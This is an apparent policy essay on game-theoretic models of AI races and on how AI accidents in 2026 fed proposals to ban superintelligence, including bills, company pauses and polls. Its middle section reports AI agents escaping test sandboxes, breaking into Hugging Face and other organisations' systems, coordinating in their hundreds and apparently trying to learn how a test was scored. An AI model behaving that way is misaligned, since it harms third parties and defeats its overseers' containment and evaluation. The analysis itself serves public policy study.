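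Others are also hopeful about cooperation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that would lead a state to race, mainly that superintelligence brings decisive military power, also imply that racing risks a great-power war and loss of control over AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider international regulation far from unrealistic if the leading nations understand these risks. An accident might help them understand.

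An accident might also make winning the race look more valuable. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that governments convinced enough about AGI to take safety seriously will also realise that economic and military predominance is at stake. If an accident raised C from 30 to 100 but also raised the value of racing alone from 10 to 25, racing against a rival that had stopped would still be worth 25 − 20, or 5. Sputnik similarly alarmed Americans and made them want more rockets.

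### Why a larger disaster may not deter anyone

The most pessimistic of these models comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025. Two states race to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them, the leader, does so. AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D. The other state, the follower, gets a share S of the benefits if AGI is safe. The expected payoffs are:

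Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state will want to lead instead of follow once V exceeds the level at which the two payoffs are equal,

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π),

and D has dropped out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In the two-state game, it corresponds to comparing the two outcomes in which exactly one state races. The racer gets 10 − 0.2C and the other gets −5 − 0.2C, a difference of 15 whatever C is. Nuclear war is different because a state that holds its fire may avoid the war altogether, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

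A state with no rival would wait to deploy AGI until it expected to gain from doing so, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two levels the "suicide region", where each state deploys to beat its rival even though it expects a net loss. The table gives an example in which I is 1, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing.

| | D = 10 | D = 30 |
|---|---|---|
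| V at which a state deploys to beat its rival | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| V at which deploying brings an expected gain | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| V at which a state deploys if it thinks its rival's AGI has only a 75% chance of being safe | 0.63 | Any value |

If an accident convinced both states that D was 30 instead of 10, neither would wait longer than before, and the suicide region would grow. The last row shows a worse case, in which a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. That state has an extra reason to deploy first, worth D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. In the example, this rises from 0.5 when D is 10 to 1.5 when D is 30, which is more than the whole cost of deployment. A warning shot could therefore speed up the race by making each state more afraid of the other's AGI. Tan observes that heads of AI companies already give this kind of reason for competing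 with developers they consider less careful.

The result assumes that an accident changes only the states' estimate of how bad a disaster would be. An accident would probably also make both states think a disaster was more likely, and under Tan's formula this would restrain them modestly. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the value at which they deployed would rise from 1.25 to 2, because AGI that fails half the time is worth less to them.

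### Changing the payoffs

One of Tan's two proposals for restoring caution is a liability that falls only on the leader, so that it does not cancel out. A developer would deposit money in advance and forfeit it for deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that a deposit of 2D would make each state wait as long as a planner who cared about both states' losses would.

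In Tan's formula, a deployer loses the deposit only if the AGI proves unsafe, but under his scheme every uncertified deployer loses it. When the loss is certain, the required deposit is 2(1 − π)D. If D is 10 and π is 0.8, that is 4 instead of 20. No one could pay either sum if D stood for human extinction. Tan accepts that no one could post 2D in that case, but he argues that even a smaller deposit would delay deployment.

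The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a treaty that gives the follower part of the profits. The share needed is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 40% in the example when D is 10 and 46% when D is 30. The more dangerous AGI looks, the closer the shares have to be to equal.

Both remedies need someone to enforce them. A government can demand deposits from companies in its own country, but no authority can collect a fine from the United States or China. Promises to share are also doubtful when the winner is expected to dominate everyone else, because it could break its promise.

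Tan allows that a warning shot would work if it were severe enough to bring in measures like these. The exception is important because accident leveraging is meant to turn alarm into rules. In the two-state game, suppose the rules imposed a penalty of more than 7 on any state that raced, perhaps through sanctions. Stopping would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, as long as C was at least 15. It would be difficult to get rival states to set up such a penalty and believe it would be enforced.

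### When stopping serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence.

In their model, each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A pausing state is less likely to win, but if it does win, its superintelligence is safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs each state C, measured against the value of a safe win. A state's expected payoff is

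P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own level of safety and r is its rival's. Both are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The next table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about the technology (W = 1 and σ = 0.1). "Well ahead" means a state has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause.

| Position | Pauses if its rival pauses, once C exceeds | Pauses even if its rival races, once C exceeds |
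|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Well ahead | 0 | 1.4 |
| Well behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose an accident raises C from 1 to 3. If the states are level, a mutual pause becomes stable, though a mutual race remains stable too. If C rose to 10, each state would pause whatever the other did. But if one state is well ahead, a C of 3 is enough to make the leader pause but not its rival. The accident would stop the leader while the other state caught up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

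An accident could also raise the level that C has to reach. Roussel and colleagues find that confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing. Doubling the uncertainty to σ = 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. An accident that removed doubts about what AI could do would raise them again.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments already see losing control as more harmful. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and an American executive order on AI safety from the same year. These show concern, but not how the American or Chinese government weighs that harm against the value of winning. Policy can also stop reflecting such concern, as when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

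### Where the two models part

The disagreement is about whether a state makes disaster less likely by stopping while its rival races. In Tan's model it doesn't, because if a state waits, its rival deploys AGI with the same chance of disaster.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the harm from a disaster, C, affects whether a state does better to pause while its rival races. When two evenly matched states race, the chance of disaster is 15%. If one pauses, the chance falls to about 12.3%, because the pausing state still has an 18% chance of winning and would win safely. If C is large enough, that small reduction is worth more than the better chance of winning that comes from racing. If the pausing state had no chance of winning, the risk would stay at 15%, so C would not affect the choice and racing would be the better reply to a racing rival, as in Tan's model.

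Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium during which both states prepare to build superintelligence safely. A state that gives up superintelligence for good has no chance of building a safe one first, so it would not get the benefit they attribute to a lone pause. In this respect, Tan's assumption fits a lasting ban better.

Tan also leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys AGI, which matters for a ban. He explains that his game starts with the race already under way and that each state assumes its rival is accelerating. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, let both countries choose caution at the start. If an accident made each state expect the other to stop, Tan's analysis would no longer apply. His result is a good reason to doubt that fear alone will end a race, but it does not show that states could not agree to end one.

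One state might also reduce the risk by stopping alone if competition made both states careless. In the two-state game, suppose the chance of disaster is 20% when one state races and 30% when both do. Against a racing rival, stopping then gives −5 − 0.2C and racing gives 2 − 0.3C, so stopping is better once C exceeds 70. Abraham and colleagues list this added risk as a possible extension of their model. An accident might therefore do most to slow a race if investigators traced it to the race itself, for example to tests that a developer skipped to finish first.

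### Accidents as focal points

If C is above 50 in the two-state game, the states still have to settle on stopping together. Cappelen and colleagues hope an accident would create a Schelling point, which could help the states do this, though they offer no test of the idea. When Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time, most chose Grand Central Station at noon.

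A public AI disaster could give states a chance to act at the same time, because each government would know that the others had noticed it too. Abraham and colleagues point out that countries need this common knowledge of the risk. If two governments are privately afraid but each thinks the other is not, both will race to develop AI.

An accident could also help rival states choose between different bans. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. States might be in a similar position. The state with the most chips would probably prefer a limit on something other than chips, and the state behind would want a limit high enough to let it catch up. If an accident pointed to one option, they might settle on it without a long argument.

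But the option that stands out may not be a good one. If an AI system caused a disaster by breaking into computer networks, governments might agree to ban AI hacking but keep racing towards superintelligence, because the prize of 10 would still be there. A ban on the capability behind the accident is also useful only if each side can check that the other is obeying it, and counting chips is usually easier than discovering what a secret system can do.

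The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may be the best precedent for how rival states respond to a shared scare. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communication link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had already been negotiating over tests since 1958. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Shared fear led to a limited agreement that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but both continued to build nuclear weapons.

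### An accident in one country

An accident may alarm one state more than the other. Suppose an accident in state A raises its estimate of C to 100, while state B still thinks C is 30. B can gain 4 by racing alone, so it will race even if A stops. A expects this and races too, despite its higher estimate of C, because racing gives it −18 and stopping gives it −25.

A might do better to compensate B for stopping. B would need more than 4 to stop, and A would lose 10 by racing alone, so any compensation worth between 4 and 10 would leave both states better off keeping the agreement than breaking it. A could offer trade concessions or access to existing AI systems. A would still have to be sure that B had stopped, and B would have to believe that A was not exaggerating the accident to keep B in second place.

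Each state's opinion of its own AI safety work would also matter. If A's developers caused the accident, A might trust its safety work less than B's. In Tan's model, A would then have a reason to hold back. But B might conclude that A was too careless to be allowed to win, and race harder. An accident caused by a fault shared by both countries' systems would be more useful for winning a ban, since neither government could easily claim that its own AI was safer.

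A government may also hide an accident. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. An AI failure inside a closed laboratory might leave nothing for foreign governments to detect, in which case it could not become a focal point.

### An accident at one firm

If the accident involves only one company, its government can shut that company down without affecting the race much. Its competitors can hire its staff and take its customers. They also have a strong incentive to argue that the fault was specific to its systems, much as Sterri and Skjelbred expect companies to describe a deadly malfunction as a glitch.

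A race between companies in the same country is easier to stop than a race between states, because one government can impose the same rule on every company at once, so none has to trust the others to stop voluntarily. Deposits of the kind Tan proposes are also practical between companies, at least for disasters small enough for a company to pay for. But the companies could still object that a domestic ban would let a foreign rival win, and their government would again face the problem of whether rival states would stop too. The accidents of July 2026 involved American companies, and by late September the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, though not to stop developing it.

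## What the AI accidents of 2026 led to

In 2026 several AI systems escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers, and their developers admitted it. Politicians then cited these accidents to argue for a ban, which makes 2026 the first real test of accident leveraging. By early December there were several bills, a voluntary agreement and some pauses at AI companies, but no ban.

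### The accidents

The most serious accident happened between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's report. The company was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

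MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* summarises the disclosures that followed. OpenAI acknowledged that the system had accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from other companies' test environments and got into the systems of three organisations. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company, after a mistake in setting up a test gave the model internet access.

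Another accident happened at OpenAI in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model got past its security safeguards and onto the internet. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task.

In November, outages disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, as Giella describes in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. The outages added to fears of cyberattacks carried out with AI, but President Trump said he wasn't worried, and his administration said they were not major coordinated attacks. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards.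 The attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

### How good a case for a ban they made

The table rates the events of 2026 on Cappelen and colleagues' three conditions: size, cause and fixability.

| Event | Size | Was AI clearly the cause? | Did the fault look fixable? |
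|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Small | Yes, OpenAI admitted it | Partly, by isolating tests better |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | Small | Yes, Anthropic disclosed it | Mostly, by setting up tests properly |
| Meta model hacks a company | Small | Yes, Meta admitted it | Mostly, for the same reason |
| OpenAI model gets online in September | Very small | Yes | Less so, because it followed the July escape |
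| November outages | Disrupted daily life | Disputed | Unknown |
| Claude models find an attack on encryption | No harm yet | Yes | Not a fault in the models, so there was nothing to repair |

The July accidents were unusually easy to attribute to AI. The companies themselves said what their systems had done, so investigators did not have to trace a virus or search for deleted conversations. No terrorist or hostile state had directed the attacks, so there was no human attacker to blame instead of the AI.

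The accidents were small. Nobody appears to have died, and most people noticed no change in their lives. A supporter of a ban could call the Hugging Face attack a near-accident, arguing that agents able to break into one company might next break into a hospital or a power company. METR's finding that the agents were only trying to understand a test can support either side. That aim sounds less frightening than trying to escape human control, but it is also disturbing that such a harmless aim led hundreds of agents to attack a real company.

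Each accident, taken alone, also looked fixable. A misconfigured test sounds like human error, which Cappelen and colleagues expected people to blame. The accidents are harder to dismiss together, because three rival companies reported the same kind of failure and OpenAI had another about two months after its first.

The November outages were larger than the July accidents, but nobody had shown that AI caused them. No developer admitted responsibility for any 2026 event that greatly affected ordinary people. The year's events therefore provide evidence about whether small accidents with a clear cause can lead to a ban, but little about what a large one would do.

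### The first responses

Congress reacted to the Hugging Face attack within days. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the means to slow, suspend or shut them down, to report incidents and to preserve the evidence. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order the shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

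The bill follows from the accident, since the obvious remedy for an AI system that gets out of control is a way to turn it off. It is much weaker than a ban, because companies could keep building more capable systems as long as they could switch them off. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reported in August that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted companies to have to report attacks by AI agents publicly, but that he stopped short of supporting even this bill.

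In early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. They gave the escapes of AI agents as their reason, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

OpenAI did more than Congress. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After the September escape, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

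An accident did stop some work on more powerful AI for a while, but one company made the decisions to stop and could reverse them. OpenAI later said that its September pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. It had the same problem as a state that stops racing while its rivals carry on.

The heads of the companies also began to call publicly for restraint. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for more oversight and a controlled pace of development. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the essay's general direction. Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the sudden alarm to the accidents and to new warnings from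 AI researchers. He thinks the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Democratic Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

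Sanders's case for the bill comes very close to accident leveraging as Cappelen and colleagues define it. His office said the law was necessary because systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their controls or entered other people's computers. He blamed "Big Tech companies" as a group instead of singling out OpenAI, much as Cappelen and colleagues advise. His office also pointed out that major AI companies had said they would halt or pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word.

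Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the main terms of the House bill:

- The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.
- Development of "advanced" AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.
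- "Advanced" would generally mean trained with at least 10²⁵ computer operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust every year.
- During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market.
- People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

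The bill could force companies to dissolve, which its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or made inoperable. The article says the bill would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots and would mostly affect the next generation of models.

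The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low by current standards. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would reach the threshold in

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly twice the threshold. The pause would therefore apply to almost any new model from a leading developer. An earlier Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *bill before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai*, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, although it proposed oversight and not a pause.

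The bill's definition of superintelligence changed in September. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they later introduced covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, in wording reproduced by Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also include systems able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

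The earlier version would also have banned AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, Astra would have been illegal under the first definition but could still be legal under the second.

The bill would also ban some "precursor" abilities that might lead to superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* adds automating or greatly speeding up AI research. An adviser who helped draft the bill said the aim was to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies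 already use AI heavily in their research, so this provision could affect them long before anyone built a superintelligence.

Some employees of AI companies supported the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The campaign group ControlAI praised the bill for defining superintelligence partly by its ability to defeat the government, because that definition doesn't require lawmakers to predict how such a system would work.

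Other people who worry about AI were less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agreed that Congress should act quickly, but thought the bill neglected alternatives such as independent organisations to check companies' safety practices. These reactions fit the worry that an accident will mainly move people towards the safety measures they prefer, and that few will choose a ban.

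Caleb Max, who heads a trade group that favours business-friendly AI laws, said the bill would ban AI in practice, since some executives might say they had already crossed its threshold. He also thought its penalties were badly defined and probably unconstitutional. The objection about the threshold is serious, because prosecutors would have to prove in court that a system exceeded human abilities across most domains.

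The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree even on much milder rules. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in early December.

### The president's answer

President Trump opposed binding limits throughout. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was winning an AI race against China and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a new model, but includes some national security measures.

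On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary and its main measures include safety assessments by internal and external auditors. A company that ignored it would be breaking a public promise but not the law. The accord allows for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

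The accord got the main American developers to accept the same measures at the same time. If a ban needs companies to act together, that is a small step towards one. However, the developers agreed only to have their work checked, and a ban would require them to stop it.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, the United States and China also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue about advanced AI, as Axios and Reuters reported. The channel resembles the communication link that followed the Cuban missile crisis. One government might use it to warn the other about an escaped system, or to explain that an AI-driven attack was an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either may build.

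Other heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced AI models. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, wanted faster action and called for pressure on AI companies in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### Polls before and after July

The available polls show no clear rise in support for a pause after the accidents, which suggests that the accidents did not change many people's minds. In April 2023, the pollster YouGov found that 69% of Americans favoured a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In 2025, Verasight found 67% support for a temporary pause. In the Data for Progress poll after the July accidents, 68% of likely voters supported a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

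Even if the last two polls had asked the same question of the same kind of sample, sampling error alone would make the results consistent with anything from a fall in support of about two and a half points to a rise of about four and a half. The later poll also asked about a bill containing a permanent ban. If people find a permanent ban harder to accept than a pause, equal support for the two could hide a real increase.

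In a June poll, likely voters clearly preferred safety standards to a ban. No poll since July seems to have repeated the question. Repeating it would have given the most helpful comparison, because a large shift towards the ban would have been good evidence that accidents can change what people want.

Polls from the autumn show widespread worry about AI but don't show what caused it. In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast". About two in three told Politico that advanced AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

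The accidents may have had more effect on politicians' attention to AI than on public opinion about it. Likely candidates for president in 2028 hurried to publish AI plans in September, and Congress considered several new bills. Political scientists would expect this from a focusing event. About two-thirds of Americans already said they favoured a pause before the accidents, which suggests that a lack of public support was not the main obstacle to one.

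### The November elections

In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors of the House bill, wants the party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda on its first day in charge. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes points out that these are separate requests. A pause would end once the new department was working, while only another act of Congress could lift the ban.

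Control of Congress makes a vote on the bill more likely, but the bill could still easily fail. Opponents in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. Trump could then veto a ban, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Democrats would need many Republican votes, at least while he remains president.

The Democrats also don't agree on what they want. The leading proposals in early December included safety standards, independent evaluation of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Lawmakers had not decided whether federal rules should replace state rules. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, was more hopeful about federal regulation than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and several states were passing laws. But the measures she had in mind would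 regulate AI development rather than end it.

On the same day, people in many places voted on measures about data centres, the large buildings full of chips where AI companies train and run their models. Reports of the results differ. Giella writes that 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres passed. Landes, citing the technology site Tom's Hardware, counts roughly 45 measures about data centres and says about 33 restrictive ones passed.

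The two counts of how many restrictions passed differ, possibly because of different definitions or an early tally. Neither report explains the difference, so it's unclear which is more accurate. By either count, restrictions passed in most of the places that voted on them.

Landes explains that voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and the strain on local infrastructure, though Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message" to Congress. Someone can oppose a data centre next door and still use AI every day, or want the company to build it in another state. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own area, but we can infer little from this about how many would support a ban on superintelligence.

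The votes could still help supporters of a ban. If enough places refuse data centres, new computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive. People angry about their electricity bills might also join a campaign against AI companies even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

Sanders returned to the ban in a Senate speech on 1 December and called AI a "national emergency". Amodei had said in 2024 that there was no emergency over AI, and after the accidents the president was unwilling to declare one. Sanders also suggested that the November outages might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns in finance, health care, transport and other services. Citing the outages is risky because their cause is still in dispute. If AI turns out to have had nothing to do with them, his opponents could dismiss the better-established July accidents as well.

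That week a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all work on the most advanced AI. It modeled the campaign on the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, expects that opposition to limits on AI will collapse suddenly once politicians start abandoning it.

### What the AI companies asked for

On 30 November, the leading AI companies again asked for limits. Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested giving the government power to block training or release. He argued that only a law could make every company comply.

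Anthropic adopted weaker versions of some of this on its own. It would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. The shortest wait Amodei proposed for the law was more than four times as long. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future. But they want the limits to rise as safeguards improve, so the plan is meant to permit superintelligence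 eventually.

The proposal would also be difficult to apply. OpenAI proposes measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare and miss improvements that come from making a model reason step by step. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because the scores come from its internal code. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

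David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules they could afford to follow and small ones could not. Safety campaigners answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. Sacks's objection explains why a large company might like audits, but not so well why Anthropic would postpone its own next model.

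Several AI companies responded to the accidents by asking for laws, though Sterri and Skjelbred had expected companies to dismiss accidents as glitches. Axios reported in late November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. But the companies mostly asked for rules that would let them keep developing AI, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

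### How much of this was due to the accidents

Some of these responses would probably have happened without the accidents, as the dates and the stated reasons show.

| Response | Legal force in early December | Connection with the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | None, a bill | Close: it followed the Hugging Face attack by days |
| OpenAI's September pause | None, a company decision | Close: it followed an escape |
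| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None, two bills in committee | Partial: Sanders already wanted a halt |
| White House accord | None, voluntary | Uncertain: companies were also warning about future AI |
| Local data-centre measures | Local restrictions | Slight: voters had other complaints |
| Anthropic's delay in training | None, a company decision | None, according to Amodei |

None of the national responses in the table had legal force. Voters imposed some local restrictions, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI systems escaping from tests.

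The main parts of the Sanders-Casar bill are also older than the accidents. On 25 March Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress protected the public from AI. The first finding in its draft was that experts and industry leaders had warned of catastrophe. On 15 June a House member introduced the *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* to create a federal department for these technologies. The 2025 Senate bill with the 10²⁶ threshold already dealt with loss of control and AI systems that scheme against people.

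Members of both parties were working on milder rules too. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 2 June discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, opened with a section on governing the most advanced AI. California and New York had gone further, passing laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. All of these measures came before the July accidents, so the accidents cannot have caused them.

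Fear of unemployment also created pressure. A Senate speech from early 2026, published by GovInfo, quotes technology executives' predictions about automation, including one that AI will automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Job losses have remained one of Sanders's main complaints about AI, so a voter who agrees with him about a pause may be more concerned about wages than about the Hugging Face incident.

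The companies had also issued warnings before July. In June Anthropic asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Amodei's essays in September and November continued that argument. The accidents probably made more people listen to him, but he did not get the idea from them.

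Two developments after July seem new: a prominent politician's demand for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and bills to let the government shut a system down. The idea of a ban was older. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had organised a public statement calling for one. This fits Birkland's view that events speed up existing trends and do not create policies by themselves. The accidents gave supporters of a ban an occasion to bring it to Congress, which had little intention of passing it.

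There is also little sign that the accidents gave governments an obvious target for a joint ban. All the July accidents involved AI systems breaking into computers without permission, so by Cappelen and colleagues' reasoning, governments should have found it natural to ban that ability. Lawmakers instead proposed shutdown switches, audits, incident reports and a new department. If people settled on any one capability, it was recursive self-improvement, which had not caused any of the accidents. Sanders and Casar's bill would restrict it, Brakel wanted immediate limits on it, and Amodei proposed a waiting period to slow it down.

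## The work of turning an accident into a ban

Bernie Sanders announced his bill about seven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he changed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it. Public alarm can fade in seven weeks. Campaigners who wanted to use an accident would try to prepare a definition, a draft law and a way to check compliance beforehand. After it, they would need a trustworthy account of the cause, a quick halt, and a way to make the halt last.

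Cappelen and colleagues don't describe this work in detail, but people who study AI governance have already done some of it for other purposes.

### Defining the ban

A court has to be able to tell that a company has broken the law before the disaster happens. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. A rule defined by its worst outcome gives a court nothing to measure until it is too late. The lawyer who wrote the post wants lines as clear as those in nuclear arms control, where officials watch for 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. (The post calls these treaty bans, but they are thresholds for inspection and export control.)

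Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ computer operations. The lawyer expects companies to get round such limits by staying just below them, much as multinationals legally avoid tax, and to treat fines as a cost of doing business.

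A fixed limit also weakens as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²² operations could match one of today's runs of 10²⁴ in a little over four years (3^4.2 is about 100).

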